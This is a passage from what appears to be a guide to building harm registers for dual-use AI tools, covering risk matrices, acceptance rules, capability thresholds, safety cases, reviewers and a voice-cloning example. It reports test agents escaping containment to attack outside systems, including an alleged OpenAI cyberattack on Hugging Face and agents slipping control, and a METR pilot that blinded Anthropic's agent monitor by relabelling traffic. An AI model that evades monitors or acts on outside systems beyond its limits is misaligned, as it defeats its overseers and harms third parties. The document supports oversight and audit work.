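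For a harm register, the most important result is that a risk matrix can do worse than ranking risks at random when their likelihood falls as their severity rises. The blog Eight to Late (2009) explains this by working through Cox's proof. For example, a simple matrix might call a likelihood high above 50 per cent and a loss high above $500,000, then rate a risk "medium" if one of the two is high and "low" if neither is. A 65 per cent chance of losing $100,000 and a 10 per cent chance of losing $650,000 would both be medium, with an expected loss of $65,000 each. A 40 per cent chance of losing $350,000 would be low, although its expected loss is $140,000.

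Registers for dual-use tools contain many risks like these, because severe harms are rarer than minor ones. Matrices are especially poor at rating the rare disasters. If a matrix's lowest likelihood band starts at zero, that band includes events that will almost never happen, so colouring any of its cells red puts some negligible risks in the top class. Cox proved that a consistent matrix can have no red cells in that band. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a massacre would then have the same colour as risks that hardly matter.

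### The case for keeping them

People can understand a matrix at a glance, and a team can fill one in during a meeting. It also shows likelihood and severity separately, which a multiplied score does not. Where the team could only guess at the numbers, recording a coarse band may be more honest.

Better design removes some of the faults. *The Risk Matrix*, a leaflet from the Winton Centre, a Cambridge group that studied risk communication, presents a matrix whose cells grow larger as the risk increases. Members of the public who used this version to compare pairs of risks got 11 of 18 questions right. That is a modest score, since guessing would have produced about nine if every question had two possible answers. The British government adopted the shape for its 2020 National Risk Register and also tied its likelihood bands to numbers, with each band five times as likely as the one before.

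It is probably harmless to display a register as a matrix but dangerous to base the release decision on one. If the developer keeps the estimates behind each cell, readers can check how far apart two neighbouring risks are. Where there are no estimates, the team should at least avoid multiplying the likelihood and severity bands, and should discuss the rare catastrophes in the bottom right-hand corner one register row at a time.

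### Adding up the rows

A tool's overall risk can be unacceptable even if every row in its register is acceptable. Suppose the developer accepts any row with less than a 1 per cent chance of a death each year, and the register has thirty rows at 0.9 per cent. If the rows are independent, the chance of at least one death in a year is 1 − 0.991³⁰, or about 24 per cent. Signatories of the EU Code have to judge the overall risk as well as each identified one, though the Code contains no formula for combining the two.

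The developer can add expected harms together only if they are of the same kind. Expected deaths can go into one total and expected financial losses into another, but adding a level 3 rating for dignity to a level 4 rating for money gives a meaningless total. The developer also has to check for double counting, since the same murder may appear under both stalking and leaked accounts.

Adding up the rows gives the correct expected total even when they are linked, but not a correct estimate of the worst year. For example, ten rows may all depend on the vetting of newsroom accounts. If a forger gets past the vetting, all ten return to their inherent ratings in the same week. It is therefore worth recalculating the total with each shared control removed in turn, which takes a few minutes in a spreadsheet and often changes which control looks most important.

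Under the Code, one unacceptable row blocks a release, because a signatory may proceed only if it has found the risks acceptable. A single row could therefore stop a tool that exposes war crimes. That is a reasonable objection, but it is weaker than it looks, because the developer is still free to change the form of the release. A more serious objection is that a team that knows one row can block its release has a strong motive to rate that row too leniently. This is a good reason to have someone outside the product team rate the rows that can block.

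A veto seems right for rows in which somebody who never agreed to the tool could die or be badly hurt, because low ratings elsewhere in the register don't help that person. The total is usually enough when the harm is money that a bank will refund. The developer should mark the veto rows before the test results arrive.

### Rules for accepting what remains

The oldest rule in common use dates from a 1949 English case about a miner killed when an unsupported roadway collapsed. The court held that an employer may omit a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. British safety law still requires employers to make risks as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

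The photo tool's main control stops four cases a year but loses £60,000 of sales, and a company that counted only its own liabilities would have left it out. But if one case in ten ends in death, the control prevents 0.4 deaths a year. At £2 million per death, roughly the value that British officials use, that is worth £800,000, not counting injuries. Under ALARP the developer must adopt it. If hiding residential streets from newsrooms too would prevent the remaining case but lose £3 million in contracts, the cost would be fifteen times the £200,000 value of the 0.1 deaths prevented. The developer could fairly call that disproportionate.

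ALARP would allow a very dangerous product if every further precaution were expensive, so British regulators pair it with an upper limit. In 2001 the Health and Safety Executive suggested that an industrial risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year is intolerable for a member of the public, whatever the benefits. The developer should apply this limit to the people most exposed, because an average over the whole population makes almost any targeted misuse look negligible. Averaged over ten million women, the photo tool's 0.1 deaths a year is a risk of 1 in 100 million, but the danger falls on the twenty women whose violent former partners use the tool. Each of them has a 1 in 20 chance of being found and a 1 in 200 chance of being killed, which is fifty times the limit. On these figures the specimen row fails, even with its control in place.

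Some developers require only that a new tool be no worse than existing systems. The same product can pass or fail this test depending on the unit of comparison. The photo tool is no worse than skilled enthusiasts when compared per picture, but it is worse when compared per year. The test also doesn't establish whether the harm from existing systems was ever acceptable.

Other developers weigh the remaining risk against the benefits. Some weighing is hard to avoid, since nobody would accept any risk from a useless product. But the photo tool benefits newspapers and their readers, while the harm falls on women who may never hear of it. With this method, a large enough readership could justify any number of victims. Anthropic's first *Risk Report* (February 2026) weighs risks and benefits even more broadly. It concludes that the company's continued development and deployment of AI pass a "societal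 cost-benefit test" because they keep Anthropic in a position to do beneficial things. That argument covers every model the company makes, so it cannot help anyone decide whether to release a particular one.

The sensible order is to apply the upper limit first, then apply ALARP to whatever passes, and consider the benefits last. A lack of benefit can then rule out a product, but no benefit can justify releasing one that exceeds the limit.

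### Thresholds of capability and thresholds of risk

Developers of the most capable models mostly use capability thresholds rather than risk thresholds. A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and severity of harm, such as "no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of a thousand deaths". A capability threshold describes what a model can do and the safeguards it would then need. Anthropic's policy sets one at the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.

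In comments on NIST's first draft, Jonas Schuett and colleagues at GovAI, a research centre in Oxford, advised against deciding on deployment by comparing risk estimates with risk thresholds. They wanted NIST to discuss thresholds more broadly and add guidance on capability thresholds. Schuett and Markus Anderljung, another of the group, had given the main reason in a paper on risk thresholds with Leonie Koessler, which argued that estimates of the risk from advanced AI are still too unreliable to determine the decision. A developer can test whether a model completes a task, but not how many people would try to start an epidemic.

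Capability is only a proxy for harm. Two models with the same test scores carry different risks if one is available to anyone and the other only to fifty hospitals, or if one is released in a country that screens orders for dangerous materials and the other in a country that does not. The reason for setting a capability threshold at one level rather than another must also, in the end, be the harm expected at that level.

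GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* combines historical cases, expert judgement and forecasting in a simple model to estimate how much harm an AI capability could add. Suppose AI raised the share of science graduates able to make a pathogen as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and helped them plan an attack. The annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent. The paper estimates that this would add 12,000 expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion, which implies around 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Capability is the only one of these inputs that a laboratory can measure, and the estimate also depends on intent. If half as many graduates wanted to attack, the same capability would presumably add about half as many deaths.

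As a compromise, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung proposed using risk thresholds to work out where the capability thresholds should be, and then deciding mainly by capability. That seems the best available use of weak risk estimates. If an estimate is wrong, the capability threshold will be set in the wrong place, but outsiders can inspect and criticise it before any particular release depends on it.

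Capability thresholds have become less precise than their supporters hoped. In its current policy, Anthropic says that it cannot specify in advance which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold. It calls instead for a "strong argument" that serious harm has not become significantly more likely, and admits that developers may differ widely over what counts as one. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the leading AI companies closely, expects any of them to rewrite a threshold that a model had technically crossed if the model seemed harmless, and to act on an obviously dangerous model even if it had technically crossed none. He considers their recent release decisions good, but thinks that the original idea of making a promise in advance and keeping it has not survived.

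### The EU sequence and the safety margin

Signatories of the EU Code estimate each risk, add a safety margin, and compare the result with tiers that they define themselves and must justify. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, though a company may add risk estimates. At least one tier must lie beyond what the model has reached, so the company always has a next tier to watch for.

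The margin has to allow for three possibilities. The source of the risk may grow, for example because a model gains abilities after the assessment. The assessment may be wrong, perhaps because testers did not find everything the model can do. Controls may fail or be defeated. The Code does not specify the margin's size beyond "appropriate".

One way to set the margin is to apply the limit to the top of the range. If the photo tool's developer wants no more than a 5 per cent chance of exceeding two cases a year, the best guess can be no higher than 2 ÷ 6.7, or 0.3. The control would then have to stop 94 per cent of cases instead of 80. Alternatively, the developer could gather better evidence. If interviews and logs from similar tools reduced the uncertainty to a factor of two, a best guess of one case a year would meet the same limit. Developers therefore have a reason to reduce the uncertainty,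 which they would not have under a flat rule such as "double every estimate".

If a risk is unacceptable, or will foreseeably become so soon, the signatory must act before going further. It can keep the model off the market, restrict it, or withdraw or recall one already released. It then adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. Repeating the assessment matters because a control can add new risks to the register. For example, newsroom accounts are a control in the photo tool's register, but someone could steal them.

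### Short of refusal

A developer can release a model in part by leaving out a function, restricting a subject or choosing its customers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company blocked biology questions at the model's launch so that people in other fields could use it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic also has a more capable model, known only as Model 2, which it uses internally and has no current plans to release. The same article, published in August, reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of Astra, which has since come out, because the company could not rule out that the model had critical cyber capabilities.

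Staged release means opening a tool to successively wider groups, with a check before each step. The best-known early example is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI published in four sizes between February and November 2019, the largest last. When it released the final version, OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The EU Code lists the usual forms today: access for vetted users first, wider access as monitoring allows, and no downloadable weights at the start. For a powerful model, internal use is also a stage. Anthropic, for example, first tried Model 2 in the parts of the company with the best controls.

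A stage of release can pass without incident and still provide little evidence that a rare harm is rare enough. Suppose the photo tool's developer opens it to 5,000 people for three months, which gives 1,250 person-years of use. With controls, the developer should expect 0.025 stalking cases in that time, so it will almost certainly see none. When nothing happens in *n* trials, the true rate is, with 95 per cent confidence, below about 3 in *n*. Treating each person-year as a trial, that means fewer than about 120 cases a year among 50,000 users, a limit too high to be reassuring.

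Even attempts would be rare. On the earlier guesses, two of the 5,000 would be stalkers, and they would make about one attempt between them. The developer can still learn a lot from a stage about common events, such as how often users try to get round the filter, how many newsroom applications are false and how quickly staff answer a complaint. Before the stage begins, the developer should write down which of these it will count and what result would stop the next step, so that the decision doesn't rest only on the absence of news reports of serious harm.

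Staging also limits the damage a mistake does before it is corrected, which is probably its greater benefit. A flaw found at 5,000 users has had a tenth as many chances to hurt people as one found at 50,000. These benefits end once the weights are public.

### Safety cases

A developer that decides to release a model has to give reasons, and a safety case presents those reasons as a structured argument. Schuett and colleagues recommend a safety case before deploying the most capable models. Under the EU Code, the written justification must include the safety margins, an account of how the company decided, and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

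For the photo tool, the main claim might be that a hosted release to 50,000 users will lead to fewer than two stalking cases a year. The supporting claims, each with its own test, would be that the filter hides residential streets, that few stalkers can get a newsroom account, and that staff will notice those who do. Laying out the claims shows that the second is weak, because the developer has never tried submitting a false application. The case could be reopened if someone publishes a way to defeat the filter or if the tool reaches 100,000 users.

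A safety case can mislead because the people who write it usually want to conclude that the system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all fourteen people on board. Engineers had completed a safety case for the fleet the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry found that the safety case had become a paperwork exercise, undermined by a general assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway, and that a careful one would have revealed the hazard. A register gives some protection against this because the safety case has to address every row.

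### One published decision: Anthropic on biological and chemical weapons

Anthropic's second Risk Report, published on 14 August 2026, is one of the most detailed public attempts to turn ratings into an overall judgement. It is 186 pages long and covers events up to 15 July. The part on misuse concerns biological and chemical weapons, and treats known weapons made by people with few resources separately from new ones made by well-funded teams.

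For new weapons, Anthropic estimates three probabilities, as Mowshowitz reports them.

| Step | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| A given threat actor attempts it | 1% | 10% |
| The attempt succeeds | 1% | 10% |
| Someone uses the weapon, or it escapes, within a decade | 5% | 20% |
| Product, per actor | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 500 |

Anthropic's overall estimate ranges from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. Those figures are exactly ten times the products of the three probabilities, so the calculation appears to assume ten threat actors. The top of the range is 400 times the bottom, and the number of actors affects the result as much as any of the probabilities.

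Anthropic treats 1 in 50 per decade, or 0.2 per cent a year, as a high estimate and calls the whole sequence highly unlikely, but it expects such a weapon to do at least ten times the damage of Covid-19. It estimates that a 1 per cent annual chance of one Covid-sized event could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. A 0.2 per cent annual chance of an event ten times as large would mean twice that, yet a risk matrix would place it in the lowest likelihood band.

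Mowshowitz thinks even the high estimates are too low. Anthropic itself says that some states probably already have such programmes, so a 10 per cent chance of an attempt seems too low for them. The chance of success also varies with how much help AI gives. He rightly objects to treating the top of the range as an upper limit when the model behind it may be wrong. Multiplying three guesses can give a reliable upper limit only if nobody has left out a route to the same disaster.

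The rest is more argument than estimate. For known weapons, Anthropic reasons that well-resourced groups could succeed without AI, so the added danger comes from groups with fewer resources. It also argues that its classifiers and other safeguards make sustained help hard to get. For new weapons, it relies on tests in which experts found the models' strategic judgement poor. It therefore treated Mythos 5 as having reached its threshold for known weapons but not the one for new weapons. Mowshowitz doubts that strategy is the obstacle, because an attacker may be held up by one technical problem that a single good answer could solve.

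The most useful disclosure is that from May 2025 to April 2026 one control, the classifiers, did not run on traffic from contractors who rated the models' answers, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) explains. An "internal use" flag had exempted this traffic, which involved about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. In February, Anthropic had rated the risk from known weapons as "very low but not negligible", and the classifiers were among its main reasons. It has now changed that earlier rating to "low", as the security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) also notes.

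Nothing suggests that a contractor used the gap to build a weapon. But the February rating described safeguards that were not fully in operation, and this is the third kind of problem that a safety margin should cover. A company that had assumed some chance of an unknown gap would have had less to correct. Anthropic is mainly worried that there may be other gaps like this one, which is reasonable.

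The final rating for these weapons is again "low". Discussing the neighbouring chapter on AI systems that act against their developers' wishes, Mowshowitz complains that neither "low" nor "very low" is strictly defined. The same terms are used for the weapons, where the lack of a definition is easier to see because numbers are available. If 1 in 50 per decade counts as low, it is unclear what would count as medium. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* describes the weapons chapters as less formalised than the one on misalignment. The weapons chapters do not turn the three probabilities into an estimate of how much Anthropic's own models add to the risk, which a release decision needs.

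The main categories omit cyberattacks, apparently because Anthropic does not consider them catastrophic enough on their own. But Anthropic restricts its models' cybersecurity functions to vetted customers, so it clearly regards the risk as large enough to affect a release. A harm register would need rows for cyberattacks.

The evidence on capability is also thin in places. *Review of the CB risk determination*, which examines Anthropic's assessment of a later model, Mythos 5.1, finds that the conclusion rests mostly on exercises that may have involved fewer than ten experts. Only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. If a model could give real help to one such expert in three, a panel of three would miss this 30 per cent of the time.

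## Reviewing the register and checking it against events

The people who write a harm register have usually worked on the tool for months and want to release it. An outside reviewer can check the register for missing affected parties, missing scenarios, unsupported ratings, and controls assumed to work without evidence.

To find missing parties, the reviewer goes through the seven classes from user to society and asks the team to explain each empty one. To find missing scenarios, the reviewer writes a short list before reading the team's, because it is hard to think of anything new after reading forty rows. The reviewer also traces each figure in the ratings to its source. The photo tool's estimate of five stalking cases a year depends on a guess that 20 users are violent men looking for former partners, and the register should label the 20 as a guess.

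A control should not lower a row's rating until somebody has tested it. If nobody has submitted a false application for a newsroom account, the reviewer should submit one or rate the row as if any stalker could get an account, which would return the estimate to five cases a year.

All of this depends on being able to see the register. *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024), from NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, suggests that outside evaluators could mainly verify companies' internal assessments, but only "to the extent that the assessments are made available".

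### Two raters, the same rows

Two people can check the ratings with the following procedure:

1. Select every row that could block the release, and a random sample of the others.
2. Rate two practice rows and compare the results, so that both raters read the scales in the same way.
3. Rate the selected rows separately, with a sentence of reasons for each. The raters see the evidence but not the team's ratings.
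4. Pick out the rows where the severity levels differ or the likelihoods differ by more than a factor of three.
5. Discuss those rows, then rate them again separately.
6. Keep the original ratings in the register beside the final ones.

The raters first work separately because whoever speaks second tends to move towards the first speaker's rating. They should then discuss why their ratings differ. If they pictured different events, the row is too vague and the team should rewrite it. If they relied on different facts, the team can look for better evidence. Saeri and colleagues give a similar reason for letting experts see one another's arguments, which is that some disagreement comes only from misunderstood definitions. If the raters understand the row the same way and still differ, the register should show both ratings, and the developer should use the higher one for any row that can block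 the release.

A simple percentage can exaggerate how well raters agree. Suppose two people each call nine rows in ten "high" without reading them. They will agree on 82 per cent of rows by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so 85 per cent agreement would be little better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance agreement. It is 1 when raters agree perfectly, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

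Raters agree fairly well on narrow questions. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), pairs of volunteers scored what published evaluation reports covered and gave the same score in 333 of 390 cases. Inter-rater alpha was 0.75 for reports issued at a model's release and 0.83 for later ones. But the volunteers were judging what a document contained, which is easier than judging how dangerous something is.

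*Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a payment protocol for AI agents, comes closer to a harm register. One rater had scored 25 threats. Eight other people did two practice examples and then answered 21 questions about each threat they rated. The researchers calculated a severity band from the answers, and it matched the first rater's band in 111 of 120 ratings. Alpha was 0.80, though with so few threats the true value could plausibly be from 0.52 to 0.98. Calculating the bands probably raised agreement, since two people can differ on several answers and still end up in the same broad band.

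Agreement was much worse in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), in which three psychiatrists used a shared eight-factor rubric to rate 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about mental health. Their reliability ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, where 1 is perfect and 0.40 is usually the acceptable minimum. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, and on one factor alpha was −0.20. Interviews suggested that they were applying different but coherent clinical philosophies, which prioritized safety, keeping the person engaged, or cultural background.

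With only three raters, the exact figures may not hold for other psychiatrists or for other fields. Psychiatrists also often disagree about diagnoses of real patients. Still, a developer should expect raters to differ over some of the most serious rows, and should not hide this with an average. If one rater gives a reply 5 for danger and another gives it 2, the average of 3.5 reflects neither rater's view. Breaking a rating into narrow questions, such as whether the attacker needs an account and whether the victim can recover, will probably help more than adding raters.

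### Internal, paid and public reviewers

An internal reviewer can read the code, logs and complaints without negotiating a contract, but works for the company that wants the release. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence criticised the practice in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". This conflict of interest is smaller if internal auditors report to the board instead of the product managers. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) notes that this kind of internal assurance has received comparatively little attention. A two-person company is too small for an internal auditor, but it could swap registers for review with another small developer.

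A paid outside reviewer has more distance from the project and may know other companies' mistakes. But such reviewers are scarce, and the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) warns that a lack of technical standards can make their work inconsistent. The developer also usually chooses and pays them, so a reviewer who wants another contract has a reason to be lenient.

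The best evidence on this conflict of interest comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to commission pollution audits and chose and paid the auditors themselves. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly selected half of the factories to have auditors who were assigned by lot, received fixed pay from a central fund and faced spot checks. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and their factories went on to pollute less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. AI developers could adopt all of the changes by paying into a common fund that assigns reviewers by lot, pays them a fixed amount and spot-checks their work.

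A public body does not need the developer's fee, and it may know about secret threats. But the UK's AI Security Institute has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). Its American counterpart also relies on voluntary agreements. It had completed more than 40 assessments by May, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). Governments also have their own interests. The blog Policy Gradients argues that executive-branch officials have no incentive to check a model for hidden objectives that favour the executive branch. Both institutes concentrate on the most capable models, so the photo tool's developer would have to find another reviewer.

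From January 2028, Illinois will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). These audits check compliance, so a company could pass one with a register that follows every rule but misses the worst scenario. The company being audited will also still hire the auditor.

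### A trial of third-party assurance

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents a complete procedure for outside reviewers: a chart of who is responsible for what, interview questions for each role, a scoring grid and a report template. Reviewers use the grid to rate both how people built the system and how well it turned out, on four levels from "lagging" to "industry-leading". One possible final grade is that the reviewer had too little access to judge, and anyone reviewing a harm register should have that option.

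Two of the researchers tried the procedure on two systems. They interviewed four people about a private firm's tool for labelling documents and seven about a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. The firm's managers had pushed for an AI project despite little evidence that it was feasible, and a designer described the result as "something that no one was asking for". An employee who used the housing tool wanted to know how it affected people but had no way to find out.

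Six experts then heard a ten-minute presentation. Most found the procedure comprehensive and easy to learn. However, one could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to it, and another thought it was less suited to general-purpose AI.

The trial shows that outsiders can discover awkward facts by asking people in different roles the same kinds of questions, but it is weak evidence that the procedure makes systems safer. The researchers tested their own design, collected no data on how the systems performed, and found the experts through their own contacts and referrals. They interviewed nobody from the communities the systems affect, although their procedure includes such interviews. The funders included NIST and PwC, an accounting firm that sells assurance services. Kim and colleagues call their evidence exploratory and say that a proper test of effectiveness would be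 randomised and follow organisations over time.

### Assessors inside the laboratory

A reviewer who sees only documents cannot tell whether a control is running. For example, Anthropic's weapons classifiers did not cover its contractors' traffic for about a year while the company relied on them in its risk rating. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a GovAI paper published in September 2026, Charnock, Williams and colleagues propose that independent assessors work in developers' offices, with the same access as employees who do similar work.

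There have been two pilots. In March 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent one person to Anthropic for three weeks to attack part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. Changing a single setting relabelled an agent's traffic so that the monitor ignored it. METR thought this flaw would have been "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure. That summer, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident. They could not query the model involved, and OpenAI could redact nearly any non-public information from their report.

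Charnock and colleagues want assessors to be present continuously and to publish detailed reports at least every three months. The developer could remove sensitive details but not findings that merely look bad. The main objections are the staff time required and the risks that trade secrets will leak and that assessors will grow too friendly with the people they assess. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating assessors, having colleagues outside the company check their findings, and making them wait before they take a job with the developer. Some senior American bank examiners already have to wait a year before working for a bank they examined. Payment for an assessment should never depend on its result.

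The Anthropic pilot is good evidence that access uncovers faults a review of documents alone would miss. Neither pilot lasted long enough to show whether assessors stay independent. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host embedded assessors, but the arrangement is voluntary and either company could end it.

### When a written warning becomes evidence

In many lawsuits, the victim has to show that the harm was foreseeable. A register row that describes the harm in advance is strong evidence that it was, so a company may prefer not to write it.

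Suppose one stalking case in fifty leads to a successful claim that costs the photo tool's developer £200,000. If the register shows that the developer foresaw the danger and did nothing, the court awards £500,000. The control still costs £60,000 a year in lost sales.

| Developer's choice | Expected damages a year | Lost sales | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not record the scenario | 5 × 1/50 × £200,000 = £20,000 | £0 | £20,000 |
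| Records it and adds the control | 1 × 1/50 × £200,000 = £4,000 | £60,000 | £64,000 |
| Records it and does nothing | 5 × 1/50 × £500,000 = £50,000 | £0 | £50,000 |

A company that considers only these costs will do best not to look for the scenario. A law requiring the row would not be enough, because the company would then save £14,000 a year by recording the scenario and ignoring it. The control would be worthwhile to the company only if the award for ignoring a known danger exceeded £640,000.

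Courts do punish companies that ignore recorded warnings. In 1981 a California appeal court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages against Ford, which had put off cheap repairs to the Pinto even though its crash tests had shown that the fuel tank was dangerous. AI companies' records are now appearing in lawsuits too. The parents of Adam Raine, the 16-year-old whose months of conversations with ChatGPT were discussed earlier, cite more than 200 mentions of suicide that OpenAI's monitoring had flagged, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. Hiring an outsider to write a report does not guarantee that the report will stay secret. Charnock and colleagues note that a federal court made Capital One hand over a consultant's report on a data breach.

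But leaving out the row protects a company less than the table suggests, because courts in negligence cases generally ask what a reasonable company would have foreseen, whether or not this one wrote it down. Third parties can use that argument too. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, describes a suit by a woman who had suffered sustained harassment and threats. She argues that OpenAI owed a duty of care to her and "other foreseeable victims".

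California's suit of 16 November 2026 supports both sides of this argument. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns a cyberattack that OpenAI's agents carried out during testing in July on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and cites nearly a decade of OpenAI's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks. A cautious lawyer might conclude that companies should warn less, though a thinner internal register would not have removed these warnings, which were public. The complaint also faults OpenAI for withholding information, alleging that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times but refused to provide full details.

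OpenAI has said that it is working on the problem and that the case targets something "every major AI lab" faces, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). The second point may help show that OpenAI was no more careless than its competitors, but it also makes the danger harder to call unforeseeable. No court has ruled on the allegations. The claims are for unfair business practices and public nuisance, so even a judgment might not settle how courts should treat a register in a negligence case.

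Laws that require documentation reduce the advantage of not recording harms, but so far only for a few companies. California's frontier AI law requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Its threshold for catastrophe is too high to cover most of the harms in a typical register. The EU Code requires written justifications, but only from its signatories. Neither requires the photo tool's developer to record the stalking scenario.

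A legislature could protect registers from use in court, as American law already protects some reports that hospitals make about patient safety. That would encourage candour, but it could also deprive injured people of their best evidence. A narrower rule might protect a row only if the developer acted on it by a date stated in the register. This would give the developer a reason both to record a danger and to act on it.

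### Harm done during testing

Charnock and colleagues recount that by September 2026, Anthropic had disclosed incidents similar to the attack on Hugging Face, and the press had reported one at Meta. In each case, a model under test had reached real outside systems, without any customer misusing a product. A register limited to released products would have had no row for these harms, since it would start with a user and a finished tool.

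The company should therefore start the register before the first test that could affect outsiders. The row for testing needs its own ratings, because the product's safeguards may be missing. California alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes protections while it experiments with its models. If so, the ratings should count only the controls on the test itself, such as isolation from the internet and live monitoring. The row should also include a way for outsiders to report an incident because, according to the complaint, OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

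Small developers can harm people during testing too. The photo tool's engineers tried it on 200 residential photographs and located 62 of them. If the pictures came from real people's accounts, the company now has a file that links those people to their homes, and a thief could use that file before the tool has any customers.

### Comparing ratings with events

After release, the developer compares the original ratings with what happens. For rare harms, a simple count is misleading because most cases never come to light. The estimate in the stalking row is one case a year with controls. If only one case in fifty is ever linked to the tool, the developer should expect to hear of one about every fifty years. The chance of a report in the first year is 2 per cent if the true rate is one case a year, and 12.5 per cent if it is 6.7, the top of the range. Because a report is unlikely at either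 rate, a year without one is almost no evidence that the rating was right. The developer should reopen the row after a single report, since that is much more likely at the higher rate.

A developer can check its estimates for common events sooner than those for rare ones. If it expected 200 attempts a month to get round the filter and logs 900, it probably underestimated the number of determined users.

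The developer can also check several rows together. If ten unrelated rows each gave a 20 per cent chance of at least one reported case in the first year, about two of them should have a case. If six do, the ratings were almost certainly too low, because six or more would have cases by chance less than 1 per cent of the time. The developer should also keep a separate list of reported harms that match no row. If three out of twelve reported harms are on that list, the team should work out which party or scenario it overlooked and search for others like it.

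Some changes should prompt a new review of a register entry before anyone reports a harm. Charnock and colleagues list several that should trigger a new assessment of a company's internal AI use, including a large gain in capability, access to new tools, changes to monitoring or permissions, and evidence that a control has failed. For the photo tool, such changes might include an update that lets it locate more test pictures, a leaked newsroom account or a doubling of the number of users. Outsiders cannot see most of these changes, so the register should name who must report each one and how soon.

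Near misses count too, although a company will be tempted to leave them out because nobody was hurt. If a man uses the tool to find his former partner's street but she moved away a week earlier, the controls have still failed.

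## A worked register for a voice-cloning tool

The following register covers a hypothetical online voice-cloning tool that a company is about to release. A user uploads 15 seconds of someone's speech and types some text, and the tool reads the text aloud in that person's voice. The company expects 200,000 users in the first year. The cases and official statistics in the register are real, but all the ratings are illustrative.

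### What the tool is good for

OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) describes early trials of Voice Engine, a model that copied voices from 15-second samples. A sample this short is enough to help people who can no longer record a longer one. Doctors used the model to restore the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour, taking the sample from a video she had recorded for a school project. Another partner provided voices that did not sound robotic for people who cannot speak, and a third translated videos while keeping the speakers' own voices and accents.

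People writing a harm register don't need to score these benefits, but they should know them to see which honest users a control would hurt. The obvious control is to make the owner of the voice read out a statement of consent. The young patient could not have done that, so the company needs another route for people like her, such as a hospital that vouches for them. It must also expect some offenders to pose as hospitals.

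### Six harms and the evidence for them

The most familiar misuse is a call in which someone posing as a grandchild asks for urgent bail money and begs the grandparent to tell nobody. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) warned about these calls again in November 2026, according to CyberSec24's *FTC Warns Families About Grandkid Emergency Scams* (2026). Some callers clone the grandchild's voice and take family details from social media. In a crueller version, the caller claims to have kidnapped someone. Fox News' *AI voice scam traps mom in 5-hour kidnapping nightmare* (2026) describes a five-hour scam in which a mother heard what sounded like her terrified daughter.

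The official totals do not isolate losses from voice cloning. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, but investment scams account for $632 million of that. Victims of "distress" scams, which include calls from people posing as grandchildren, reported losing just over $5 million, and it is unclear whether every caller in that group used a clone. The true loss could also be much higher, since many victims never report the crime or never realise that the voice was artificial. The FTC recorded $3.5 billion in losses to impostors of all kinds in 2025, but did not separate out calls from supposed relatives or calls that used AI.

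The best evidence that a cloned voice can defeat a bank's voice identification is a 2023 test in which the journalist Joseph Cox got into his own Lloyds Bank account by playing a clone of his voice to the bank's telephone system. He also had to give his date of birth, which a thief could often find. There seems to be no well-documented theft by this method. The FBI's figure of $359.7 million for account takeovers should not go in this row, because it describes a scam in which criminals pose as the bank's support staff rather than as customers.

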